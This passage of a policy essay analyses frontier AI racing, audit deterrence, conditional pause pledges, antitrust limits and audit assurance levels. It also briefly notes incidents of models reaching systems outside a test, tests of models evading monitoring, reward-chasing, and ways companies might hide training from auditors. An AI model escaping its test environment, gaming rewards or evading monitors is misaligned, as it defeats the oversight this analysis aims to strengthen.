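A one-sided audit can do much more if B isn't tempted to cheat. Suppose that racing alone is so dangerous that its payoff is 2 instead of 4. The game is then a stag hunt even without an audit, and B prefers to pace if it thinks A is at least 50 per cent likely to do the same. An audit proving that A has slowed down would therefore persuade B to slow down too. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a race between states to build superintelligence is a stag hunt, so even very imperfect verification could be enough for cooperation. The worse the race is for everybody compared with cooperation, the less trust each side needs.

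Whether companies are in that position depends on how much danger they face. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose their speed continuously while safety research advances at a fixed rate. When the danger is low, no monitoring can sustain pacing, because racing is more profitable. When it is high, firms can sustain pacing however slowly they learn about each other's progress. In between, both pacing and racing are stable. In one example from this middle range, a leader that slows until its rival catches up and then races again earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit, against 0.3448 if it never slows. That difference of only 1.5 per cent is enough to keep a profit-maximising firm racing against a rival that won't stop.

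An audit of A may also calm B by showing how far behind A is. In the model in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a leader rushes partly because it doesn't know how close its rival is to deploying a decisive system. Reliable monitoring that shows the rival is far from deployment removes that pressure. This helps when the laggard accepts an audit, but if the leader accepts one, the laggard may learn that it has even less time than it feared.

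### How quickly auditors must find cheating

Auditors who catch every cheat may still catch it too late. Suppose the payoffs are monthly and the auditors discover cheating after L months, when both companies start to race. Each company values next month's payoff at δ times this month's, where δ is between 0 and 1. The first L months then account for a share 1 − δ^L of the total value of the future, and all later months for the remaining δ^L. Cheating is worth the same as a steady monthly payoff of

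4(1 − δ^L) + δ^L = 4 − 3δ^L.

This is the earlier formula with δ^L in place of q, so pacing holds when δ^L is at least 1/3. If auditors also miss some cheats altogether, the condition becomes qδ^L ≥ 1/3, and auditors have to find the rest much sooner.

| Value of next month relative to this month (δ) | Longest delay if auditors find every cheat | Longest delay if they find half |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 21 months | 8 months |
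| 0.9 | 10 months | 4 months |
| 0.7 | 3 months | 1 month |

A δ of 0.9 is far too low for interest rates to explain, since it makes a payoff a year away worth only 28 per cent of one today. At an ordinary discount rate of 3 per cent a year, companies could tolerate a delay of more than 36 years. The lower values make more sense if they reflect the chance that the race ends. If there is a 10 per cent chance each month that someone builds a system that settles the competition, later payoffs matter less and a cheat cares less about being found out. The case for fast audits therefore depends on the belief that a temporary lead could soon become permanent.

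If that belief is right, annual audits are too infrequent. A company could start cheating the day after the auditors leave and have 12 months before they return. At δ = 0.9, cheating would then be worth 3.15 a month, slightly more than the 3 from pacing. If auditors instead came unannounced, with a one in twelve chance of arriving in any month, the company couldn't time its cheating to follow a visit, and the average value of cheating would fall to about 2.7. At δ = 0.7, even surprise visits once a year on average would fail to deter cheating. Evaluators with continuous access could still deter it at that δ while missing half of all cases, if they found the rest within a month.

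In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh also derive the longest tolerable delay in seeing a rival's new capabilities for the middle range of danger. Firms in their model see these capabilities only when the rival deploys them, so a firm that cheats can first build a lead in private. They suggest that an embedded evaluator such as METR could shorten or remove this delay by tracking models before release. The evaluator would have to be free to tell the rival, or someone who can act on the rival's behalf, what it has seen.

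The relevant delay also includes the time a company needs to respond. Gan calculates how long a country that has paused would stay ahead if a follower six months behind secretly resumed work. The lead would last 12 months if the follower resumed at the start of the pause, 8.6 months if it resumed after one year and 5.7 months after two, because both countries' computing power keeps growing while their models don't improve. Discovering the violation after ten months would be soon enough if the follower resumed at the start of the pause, but too late if it resumed a year in. An inspection schedule that works when companies sign an agreement may therefore need tightening every few months.

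### Larger prizes and other racers

The payoff for breaking away may be far higher than 4. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, in the Los Angeles Times, reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were both heading in September for stock market listings that might break records. OpenAI said it would hold off for the year while it continued its safety work, but Anthropic listed its shares in November. If investors would reward a clear lead so richly that the payoff for racing alone were 10, auditors would have to catch seven in nine cheats, and at δ = 0.9 they would have little more than two months to do it.

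Companies may care about beating each other as well as about their own results. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models competing economies that subtract some multiple of their rival's capability from their own. If the companies in the example do the same with payoffs, one that subtracts half of its rival's payoff will pace only if the detection rate is at least 71 per cent, instead of 33, assuming that discovery returns both to the racing payoffs. A company that subtracts all of its rival's payoff gains nothing from mutual restraint, so it will not pace under any audit.

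A limit's terms can reduce the temptation to cheat. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) argues that the most stable agreement is the one that least improves the first defector's chance of winning. If a gentler limit cut the reward for cheating from 4 to 3.5, auditors would need to catch only one cheat in five. Amodei similarly thinks countries would give up little strategic advantage by slowing from extremely fast progress to somewhat fast progress. But a gentler limit also provides less safety, so the 3 that each side gets from pacing may fall too.

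The example also assumes that both companies see the same payoffs. A company that thought the dangers exaggerated might prefer that both race rather than pace themselves, and auditors can't make it want restraint. Recent incidents may be narrowing the disagreement about the dangers. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports that three of the companies that signed the White House accord have disclosed incidents in which their models reached systems outside a test, including four cases at Anthropic.

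A third company that keeps racing is a more serious problem. If it can take customers from A and B, both are always in the right-hand column of the payoff table, where pacing earns nothing. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) models three laboratories with illustrative numbers, some from a scenario by the AI Futures Project. When all three race, each spends half of its computing power on making models more capable, and the chance of catastrophe is 75 per cent. If one laboratory cuts that research to almost nothing, the others still spend 35 per cent of their computing power on it, and the risk falls to 57 per cent. If all three made the same cut, the risk would fall to 6 per cent. The laboratory that cuts alone achieves about a quarter of the possible reduction and finishes about four years behind its rivals.

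Those percentages depend heavily on the scenario, but the direction is plausible. Each laboratory in the model gets the whole benefit of its own speed but bears only part of the added danger. More laboratories make this worse, raising the risk from 53 per cent with two racing to 81 per cent with four. Alberto, who writes a newsletter on AI, thinks that Anthropic and OpenAI now dominate the frontier and that others will struggle to catch up. If he is right, a deal between the two could hold for a while without the rest.

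The White House accord also includes Google, Meta and xAI, but its auditors have no speed limit to enforce. Racing doesn't count as cheating, so a company that races alone still gets its payoff of 4. The audits might still reduce risk by making companies work harder on safety. In Gan's model, raising each laboratory's share of computing power for safety from 5 to 25 per cent lowers the risk from 75 to 54 per cent. The laboratories offset part of the improvement by racing faster. Adding a common speed limit would lower the risk to 4 per cent.

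Foreign laboratories that American auditors can't enter are in the same position as the third company, with no chance of being detected. Some slowdowns could still work despite them. In Gan's model of two countries, the follower needs 12 months to close a six-month gap even if the leader stops completely, because the follower makes most of its progress by copying and has less to copy as it catches up. A leader that only slows down can stay ahead indefinitely if it still progresses at least as fast as the follower could through its own research alone. On those assumptions, American companies could slow down for some months, but a long halt would need the follower's agreement.

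### What a first mover might gain

Amodei rejects the idea that caution must be a sacrifice. He says Anthropic has always wanted to start a "race to the top" by showing that a careful company can succeed commercially, so that companies compete on safety. In the example, this amounts to adding a bonus, b, for being the first to admit auditors. If b is larger than the cost of the audit, A should go first whatever it expects B to do. B then has a reason to follow, because it would otherwise keep losing recruits or customers to A.

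The most believable benefit of accepting audits first is probably that it would help a developer recruit and keep staff. July's open letter showed how many laboratory employees worry about the pace of AI development, and the September agreement among chief executives came after an Anthropic researcher resigned with a warning about the technology. A laboratory that lets outsiders check its claims may keep such employees more easily. Customers might also prefer an audited supplier, especially if its agents will have access to their systems, but they would need to be able to tell a thorough audit from a superficial one. Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution told the Los Angeles Times that until companies settle their commitments and publish them, the auditors remain a voluntary measure that the companies control.

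The first company to work with evaluators will also have the most experience to offer when others write the standards. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, objects to that influence. He fears that a few powerful laboratories in one country would agree on the standards and on how fast the technology may advance. His objection is a good reason for governments to keep control of the process, but it also implies that influence over the rules is worth having. Alberto mentions and sets aside a cynical reading of Amodei's essay as marketing before a share sale. That reading also implies a benefit to the company, since the essay could only have worked as marketing if investors or customers value restraint.

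Part of the bonus disappears as soon as rivals catch up, which OpenAI promised to do almost at once. This would disappoint a first mover that wanted only to stand out, but not one that wanted rivals to follow. The larger problem is that a company can earn the bonus by admitting auditors and still race. Without an audit of B, pacing would be A's better choice only if the market rewarded A specifically for slowing down, and by more than 1. A gives up 1 by pacing, whether B paces or races, which is a third of what A would earn if both companies paced.

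## Promises that depend on what rivals do

A company that slows down alone falls behind its rivals, so several developers have made their restraint depend on what others do. These pledges are a type of if-then commitment, in which a company states in advance how it will act if a certain event occurs. The event may involve the company's own models, such as a failed safety test, or a competitor's behaviour. In 2026 Anthropic replaced a promise about its own models with several that depend on what its competitors do.

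### Anthropic's promise before and after February

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, stated that it "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company's models outgrew its safety procedures, according to a passage that PC Gamer quotes. This requirement applied regardless of what competitors did.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, dropped that duty. The company argues that the danger to society depends on what every developer does. If one paused while others went ahead with weak protections, it says, the least careful would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan told TIME, in an interview quoted by Futurism, that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic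 conceded in the new policy that this situation had not yet arisen, so the promise was never tested.

Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely regard the change as a broken promise. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post by an Anthropic insider, points out that the company had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adhere to similar ones. That is a fair reply on the wording, but it also means the original pledge depended partly on what rivals did. The insider accepts that readers could easily have thought otherwise.

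The Center for AI Safety, in *Department of War, Anthropic, and National Security*, warned of a vicious cycle in which looser commitments speed up development, and faster development gives companies a reason to loosen their commitments further. Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it could still pause whenever it thought fit. Its later six-week training delay shows that this freedom has some value, but a rival deciding whether to slow down can't rely on Anthropic to use it.

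### Clauses about competitors

An appendix to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), effective from 8 July, sets out what Anthropic will do in three situations that depend on its competitors. In each situation, Anthropic has to act only if there is "clear" or "strong" evidence about those competitors.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allows the company to lower its own requirements if a rival releases a model with similarly dangerous capabilities but without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm rigorously that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully add to the risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. Google DeepMind wrote more vaguely in its Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 that its adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether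 others across the field adopted similar ones.

Without proof of what its rivals are doing, OpenAI keeps its safeguards, but Anthropic may carry on without delay. This is because OpenAI needs proof that a rival is careless before it may relax its safeguards, while Anthropic needs proof about its rivals before it has to delay.

| Pledge or clause | What must be true of rivals | What the company then does | If nobody can tell |
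|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, when it leads | None will soon have a "highly capable" model | Delays until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead | No duty to delay |
| Anthropic, when rivals are careful | All with such models, or about to have them, can make that argument | Matches or exceeds their safeguards, delaying if necessary | No duty to delay |
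| Anthropic, when a rival has a better safeguard | The safeguard is a significant improvement that Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost | Makes a significant effort to match it, but need not delay | No duty to act |
| Anthropic's June statement | Others at or near the frontier verifiably slow or pause | Expects to do the same | Carries on |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | One has released a dangerous model without comparable safeguards | May lower its own safeguards, within limits | Keeps its safeguards |
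| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Others do not adopt similar protocols | May not adopt its own | Not stated |

The first two clauses apply only to "highly capable" models, a threshold that Anthropic reworded in both April and July. The July version is met if a model could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost. It is also met if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automated research, and looks likely to accelerate further. Doubling the speed means fitting two years of progress into one, so if a normal year multiplies the effective scale of training by 9, a year at double speed multiplies it by 81.

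METR found in November that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier. That seems similar to the policy's threshold, but it doesn't show whether Anthropic has crossed it, because the policy compares current progress with the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. Under the policy, Anthropic decides whether it has crossed the threshold.

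### The June statement

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an essay published in June, goes further than the appendix because it covers slowing development as well as safeguards. The company writes that it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing frontier development. If systems existed to verify that other developers at or near the frontier had done so, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause" too. The Anthropic Institute, the company's policy research arm, would help to build these systems.

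The word "expect" makes this closer to a forecast than a promise. Marcus, in *No, Anthropic did not call for a pause on AI development*, calls it rhetoric that required no sacrifice, timed for the share sale, about an option the company is unlikely ever to take. He is right that Anthropic gave up nothing at the time, but the statement could still matter later, because a working verification system would remove the company's main stated reason for carrying on.

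Anthropic wants laboratories in several countries to stop under the same conditions, which would be hard to arrange. The Council on Foreign Relations describes the proposal as an extremely complex process of arms control. Anthropic itself says that developers can hide training runs far more easily than states can hide missile silos, and that a company that secretly continued could inherit the lead. One important foreign developer that refused inspection might therefore be enough to keep that condition from being met.

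### How two pledges can block each other

Suppose companies A and B have both made sincere conditional pledges, and neither has admitted auditors.

1. A promises to slow down once it has proof that B has slowed down. B makes the same promise about A.
2. A looks for proof. B has published a safety policy and its chief executive has given reassuring interviews, but no outsider has seen its training schedule. A carries on.
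3. B looks for proof about A, finds much the same, and also carries on.
4. Three months later, each company releases a stronger model. Each now has good evidence that the other did not slow down.

Both companies have kept their pledges, and could keep doing so until one of them built something dangerous. An auditor who checked only for compliance would pass both every time, because the pledges' conditions were never met.

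Now suppose that A and B admit auditors in January, before either has slowed down. By February the auditors can report reliably on both companies, and they report that both are training at full speed. Each company now has proof of what the other is doing, but neither company's condition is met, because each is waiting for the other to slow down.

The companies therefore also need a way to start together. Each could sign an order to slow down and leave it with the auditors, to take effect only when the auditors hold both, much as a lawyer holds signed contracts until both sides of a house sale are ready. The strongest argument for accepting audits in advance is that auditors already at work could soon tell whether both companies had obeyed. If the orders took effect on 1 March, the auditors could check by the middle of the month, and if B hadn't slowed down, A could resume after losing about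 two weeks. Auditors hired on 1 March would first have to obtain access and learn what normal activity looked like, and meanwhile A would be slowing down without knowing whether B had done the same.

OpenAI's brief training pause, which it disclosed by September, and Anthropic's delay from November both happened without any such arrangement. Neither company waited for proof about the other. This counts against the view that no company can slow down without regulators' input, which Semafor attributes to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind. But the pauses lasted weeks and came at different times, so they could not show that the two companies would hold back together.

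Even excellent auditors can't supply the terms missing from a pledge. In the June essay, Anthropic says that a credible pause must specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates, but its own statement specifies none of these. Suppose company A pledges to slow down if company B does, and B then cuts the computing power it uses for research by 20 per cent, while better algorithms let it progress as fast as before. Auditors can certify the cut, but they can't say whether B has "slowed down" if A never defined the term. If A is also the judge, it can always say the evidence isn't quite strong enough. And without an agreed end, each company has to worry that the other will resume first, perhaps with a new model ready to train.

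### Four ways to pause together

The most developed scheme for a joint pause comes from Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing* (2023). Its trigger is a test result, so nobody has to volunteer to go first. A dangerous result at one company starts a pause at all of them, in five steps:

1. Evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training and deploying it and similar models, restricts access to similar ones already in use, and publishes no related research.
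3. The other developers learn of the failure and do the same with their own similar models.
4. Investigators find out why the model failed, and developers put safeguards in place.
5. Work resumes once the models meet a safety threshold, which may be stricter than the threshold for stopping.

Alaga and Schuett describe four versions, which differ in what has to happen before the first test and in who is in charge afterwards.

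| Version | Before the first test | Who tests | Who alerts rivals | Who enforces the pause | Who lets work resume |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Nothing | Developers or a third party | Developers, by publishing results | Nobody, though the public and whistleblowers apply pressure | Each developer |
| Pausing agreement | Developers sign a joint contract | An outside auditor | The developer whose model failed | The other developers, through contractual penalties | The developers together |
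| Shared auditor | Each developer signs with the same auditor | That auditor | The auditor | The auditor | The auditor |
| Legal requirement | Legislators or regulators adopt binding rules | An outside auditor | The regulator | The regulator, with fines | The regulator, on the auditor's advice |

Alaga and Schuett like the voluntary version least. A company might not publish a bad result, and the public can't pressure it over a model that nobody outside the company has heard of. This problem has grown as companies have come to rely on unreleased models for their own research. Under a pausing agreement, a developer could pay the penalty and carry on. Alaga and Schuett also doubt that companies would sign one.

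They find the shared auditor particularly promising, as a compromise between what would be good for society and what companies might accept. Their main worry is that developers would hesitate to let one organisation stop their work, which could cost them billions of dollars. If developers hired different auditors instead, those auditors would struggle to agree on a danger threshold, and a company that had fallen behind might welcome a failed test as a chance to catch up.

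In 2023 Alaga and Schuett could think of only one organisation, ARC Evals, able to act as a shared auditor. ARC Evals is now METR, and in a single month of 2026 it examined internal models at four rival developers. But it had no contractual power to make all four pause if it found something alarming at one.

The scheme also leaves important terms undefined. Alaga and Schuett don't say how dangerous a result must be to trigger a pause, or how closely another company's model must resemble the one that failed. A developer told to stop because of a rival's test would surely argue that its own model was different.

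They would also forbid participants to release the weights of frontier models, because nobody can restrict access to a model that others have already downloaded. That would exclude companies such as Mistral, which publishes its weights. Mistral objects more broadly to safety rules that penalise open models. It told Axios that it is itself a risk for a few companies to decide behind closed doors what is safe for everyone else (*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026).

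### Competition law

The Sherman Act, the main US competition law, forbids agreements in restraint of trade. Courts weigh the benefits and harms of most agreements between competitors, but they condemn a few types, including agreements to restrict output, without considering the justification. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) argues that a joint pause has the form of an agreement to restrict output, since competitors would be agreeing not to develop and release products. The features that make a pause work, such as firm commitments, duties to notify and penalties for cheating, would also help a plaintiff prove that an agreement existed. The signed orders in the example of A and B would probably have the same problem.

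A safety defence may fail even in a court willing to weigh it. When a professional association of engineers banned competitive bidding, it argued that price competition would endanger the public, and the Supreme Court rejected the argument as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead thinks a court might treat frontier AI more leniently, because a catastrophe would mostly hurt people outside any transaction. But a company's lawyers would have to consider the risk of years of litigation and triple damages.

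The antitrust risk varies among the four versions. Felstead sees little concern when a company pauses alone under public pressure, because it has made no agreement. A joint contract carries the most risk. Separate contracts with a shared auditor are easier to defend because the companies make no direct agreement with each other. Alaga and Schuett imagined that separate contracts would avoid the problem, though they stress that they are not antitrust experts. Felstead is less confident, because one company's failed test would still hold back another's products. A statute would largely remove the risk, since companies that obey a binding law are not conspiring, but Felstead saw no sign in June that one was imminent.

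Amodei has asked the government for antitrust waivers so that companies can coordinate, whereas Altman says they can start work without an exemption. Altman is right about admitting evaluators, because each company can do that alone. Amodei's request matters more once the companies want to agree on a common limit. A promise by federal officials not to prosecute would protect the companies only partly, because it would not bind state attorneys general or private plaintiffs. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission have opened an inquiry into new guidance on collaboration between competitors, and Felstead wants the agencies to state in that guidance when courts should weigh the benefits of a safety pause.

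Racing carries legal risks too. On 12 November, four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, accusing the companies of building systems they do not understand or know how to control, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*.

### "Not a safe AI company"

On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published the MisAnthropic Statement. It says that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company" and accuses the firm of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing to build it first. The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026) counted at least 80 prominent signatories, including the Nobel laureates Oliver Hart and Sheldon Glashow, and the Center later reported more than 1,000. Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe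 AI company?* notes that the signatories include both advocates of slowing AI down and supporters of faster progress. One signatory, Igor Babuschkin, co-founded xAI, a competitor.

The February policy change is central to the accusation. According to Exame's *'A Anthropic não é uma empresa de IA segura'* (2026), Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, argues that a company can't convincingly present itself as safe while weakening its earlier commitments. Exame observes that his statement is about the company's conduct and is not a technical test of its models. It therefore gives no reason to think Claude is more dangerous than its rivals, but it is relevant to how far others should trust Anthropic's future promises.

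Anthropic did not immediately respond to The National, but it had defended conditional restraint in the June essay. It said there that one laboratory could pause at once, but that this would only change which company is in front and would not start the wider deliberation that is needed. This defence is sound if rivals would carry on. Anthropic can't know that they would, although OpenAI's quick promise to match its evaluators is only weak evidence that they wouldn't.

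The defence is weakest when Anthropic is ahead, because a leader can slow down for a while without letting a less careful developer take the lead. The policy therefore requires a delay when Anthropic leads with a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The company has told investors that its accelerated development is "strengthening our leadership position", according to the Center for AI Safety. But Amodei thinks a few months is about the largest lead any American company has, and a lead that short may impress investors without being long enough to require a delay.

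Audits of Anthropic's rivals could supply the missing evidence. If the audits showed that every competitor was far from building such a model, Anthropic's policy would require it to wait until it could make a strong argument that the risk was contained. Companies that have fallen behind would then have a selfish reason to let auditors in, provided they were willing to let their investors learn that they were behind.

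## What an audit must prove before others can rely on it

An audit of a rival could oblige Anthropic to delay a model only if the auditors were sure that the rival wasn't hiding a similar one. Auditors can confirm what a company shows them much more easily than they can prove that it has shown them everything. Brundage and colleagues therefore grade audits by how far others can rely on their conclusions, using four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). At each higher level, auditors have more access to the company and rely less on its unverified claims.

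### Four levels of assurance

An AAL-1 audit covers one AI system. The auditors question several versions of it through an API, the interface that other software uses to reach a model, and they can switch off the filters that block dangerous requests. They also interview key staff, but they accept the company's written statements about training. This is enough to find dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out, and glaring gaps between the company's policies and its documents. The audit won't reveal an ability that takes skill to draw out, a safeguard that exists only on paper, or anything the company conceals. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes a typical case, in which OpenAI's answers to an "assurance checklist" made METR more confident in its test results for GPT-5.

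At AAL-2, auditors base their conclusions mainly on evidence they gather themselves. They see samples of training logs, records of how the company allocates computing power, and reports of past incidents. They rerun some of the company's own tests, and they compare statistical signatures to check that the model they examined matches the one in public use. They can catch sloppy work and cherry-picked results, but only in the areas they sample, so they would miss a secret system elsewhere in the company.

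AAL-3 auditors stay for years, with full access to every model and the authority to examine any decision. Automated tools monitor for changes between their reviews. This arrangement should catch most concealment, including large undisclosed training runs if records of computing power are good enough. Brundage and colleagues still think that a very sceptical outsider would not rely on AAL-3 when the stakes are highest, because a determined company might tamper with the monitoring.

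AAL-4 is meant to satisfy an outsider who has to rely on the audit. Several independently chosen teams make unannounced inspections, hardware certifies what it has run, and engineers take sample chips apart to look for tampering. These checks should reveal even fairly small hidden training runs, though a completely new method of evasion might still work.

| Level | Duration | Example of a conclusion | Estimated cost | Readiness, as forecast in January 2026 |
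|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | Three weeks of tests found no sign that the system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks | $300,000 to $600,000 | Already achievable |
| AAL-2 | Months at least | The company's test results are reproducible, and it followed its release procedure for this model | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3 | Several years | No undisclosed training run exceeded the agreed size | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
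| AAL-4 | Continuous | The company obeyed the agreed restrictions, even allowing for attempts to evade them | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

The cost estimates are loose, as Brundage and colleagues admit, but money is unlikely to be the main obstacle. Even $5 million a year would be half a per cent of the $1 billion research budget at which Anthropic's June framework would start to apply. Qualified people are harder to find. In Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, argues that an audit team must have a counterpart for every role on the development team, because nobody can audit a job they don't understand.

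### The forecasts against the events of 2026

The forecast for AAL-2 was roughly right about access. In March METR (2026) published a review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, after reading an unredacted version. METR staff then worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, with access to data on training, computing power and unreleased models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Their work there had much of the depth of an AAL-2 audit but little of its breadth, because they were studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. A full audit would also have examined security, past incidents and how managers make safety decisions.

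The forecast also depended on shared audit methods, which are late. Krywko reported in September that there was still no standard for a rigorous audit.

Early 2027 now looks too soon for AAL-3, which requires auditors to have a continuous presence and full access to all of a developer's models. METR's six embedded staff have the continuous presence, but they can't see the architecture of Anthropic's models. When Brundage and colleagues wrote, researchers had tried some of the privacy techniques needed for AAL-4 only on small systems outside commercial use, and the late-2027 date for that level depended on heavy investment beginning soon.

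An auditor hired on 31 December under the White House accord would have one month before the board committees meet. Judged on duration alone, that is enough time for an AAL-1 audit but not for an AAL-2 audit.

### Matching levels to promises

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies, but they don't match levels to particular promises. The matches in this table are inferred from what they say each level can detect.

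| Promise | Lowest level that could support it | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| "This model was tested" | AAL-1 | The company may run a riskier version elsewhere |
| "This company follows its own policy" | AAL-2 | Staff may have broken the policy in cases outside the sample |
| "No undisclosed large training run took place" | AAL-3 | Someone may have tampered with the records or left chips out of them |
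| "This company is keeping to a limit on pace" | AAL-3 between companies, AAL-4 between hostile states | The limit may measure the wrong thing |

The first promise is modest, but people easily read too much into it. A company may have dozens of versions of a model, including internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. An accurate, favourable test of the public version can therefore give a misleading picture of the company.

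For the second promise, the strength of the conclusion depends on the sample. Suppose a company made 200 safety decisions in a year and its auditors check 30 at random. If staff broke the policy ten times, the auditors have an 81 per cent chance of finding at least one breach. If staff broke it once, the chance is only 15 per cent. An AAL-2 audit can therefore support the claim that a company generally follows its policy, but not that it always does. When METR published its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), it acknowledged a further weakness, that its methods would not hold up against a developer that tried to game them.

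A rival that held back would be relying on the fourth promise. In the earlier example of two companies deciding whether to race, AAL-3 should be enough without AAL-4, even though a rival has every reason to be sceptical. Auditors there needed to catch only one cheat in three to make cheating unattractive, and AAL-3 auditors should catch most. If the prize for breaking away were so much larger that auditors had to catch seven cheats in nine, AAL-3 might no longer be enough.

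### Proving that nothing is missing

The last two promises are claims that something did not happen. Auditors could read every training log a company gave them and still miss a run that it left out, so they need evidence that the records are complete. Sampling more of the records doesn't help, because a run missing from them can't be in the sample.

Compute accounting starts from the hardware instead. If auditors know how many chips a company has and how long they were switched on, they can work out the total computing available and subtract every use the company can document. The remainder is the most computing it could have hidden. The following example uses invented figures.

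1. A company has 100,000 AI chips, which in a 30-day month provide 72 million chip-hours.
2. Its records account for 97 per cent of them as known training runs, customer use or idle time, which leaves 2.16 million chip-hours unexplained.
3. If each chip performs about 1.4 × 10^18 useful operations an hour, the largest run it could have hidden that month is about 3 × 10^24 operations.

The unexplained chip-hours in a month could supply at most about 3 per cent of the 10^26 operations at which California's law applies. Over a year, they could add up to nearly 4 × 10^25 operations. A run of that size could matter a great deal, because most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10^26. The company would have to account for about 99 per cent of its chip-hours to bring the monthly ceiling down to 10^24.

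The arithmetic works only if the list of chips is complete and the labels are accurate. A company could rent extra chips through a subsidiary or record training as customer use. False labels are especially hard to spot in reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, because much of the computing power goes into generating answers, as it does when the model serves customers. Brundage and colleagues therefore want research into "proof of training", which would let a company show mathematically how it had used its chips. Some dangerous acts, such as an employee switching off a safeguard or copying a model onto a USB stick, need too little computing power to leave a noticeable gap in the accounts.

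If a developer hid a run from auditors, someone at the company would probably know. Brundage and colleagues propose paying whistleblowers to report computing power that is missing from the accounts. Suppose 20 employees know about a hidden run and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of reporting it. There is then a 64 per cent chance that at least one of them does. If a reward raises each person's chance to 10 per cent, the overall chance rises to 88 per cent. But if AI agents do most of the work and only five people know, the overall chance falls to 41 per cent, even with the reward. Whistleblower rewards may thus become less useful as companies automate their research, which is also when hidden runs become more dangerous.

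Auditors also need a rule for when a company refuses them access. If the company has no good reason, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw an unfavourable conclusion, as financial auditors do. Otherwise, a company could make any audit inconclusive by withholding crucial evidence.

### What an auditor of pace would measure

A complete set of records would show what a company trained, but an auditor would still have to decide how much progress the company had made. A limit on computing power alone would be the easiest to check, but it would miss progress from better algorithms. Pachocki's proposal relies on pretraining loss, alongside other measurements. Each company would promise not to pass a set level until its ability to understand and monitor its models had reached a milestone. The auditor would also have to measure that ability, which has no established measure.

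Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. One is that loss misses the gains from reinforcement learning, so GPT-4.5 looks stronger than o3 by that measure. OpenAI's figures over a longer period show the same problem. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz observes that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. An auditor who relied on loss alone would have reported that OpenAI had made almost no progress.

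Kaplan also warns that companies could game the measure. A limit on loss might push them towards more reinforcement learning, in which badly designed rewards can teach a model to chase scores. Loss is also hard to compare between companies, because it depends on the test text and on how each model divides text into pieces. An auditor could reduce this problem by comparing each company only with its own baseline, using private text that no developer had seen.

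Kaplan would combine several measures, including tests of finished models, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and estimates of how much AI speeds up research. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) provides the usual way of combining test results, which places models and tests on one scale so researchers can compare models that have no tests in common.

METR used Anthropic's version of that index in its autumn study, and the result depended on which companies' models were included. Infobae reports that progress since October 2025 had been 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. When METR added other companies' models, the figure fell to 1.4, according to Globaia. The lower figure could be closer to the truth if Anthropic had trailed its rivals in 2025, or too low if those rivals had tuned their earlier models to the tests.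 If a limit had allowed progress at up to 1.5 times the old rate, Anthropic would have broken it by the first calculation but not by the second. The limit would therefore need to specify the calculation in advance, and the baseline audit would need to record the data for it.

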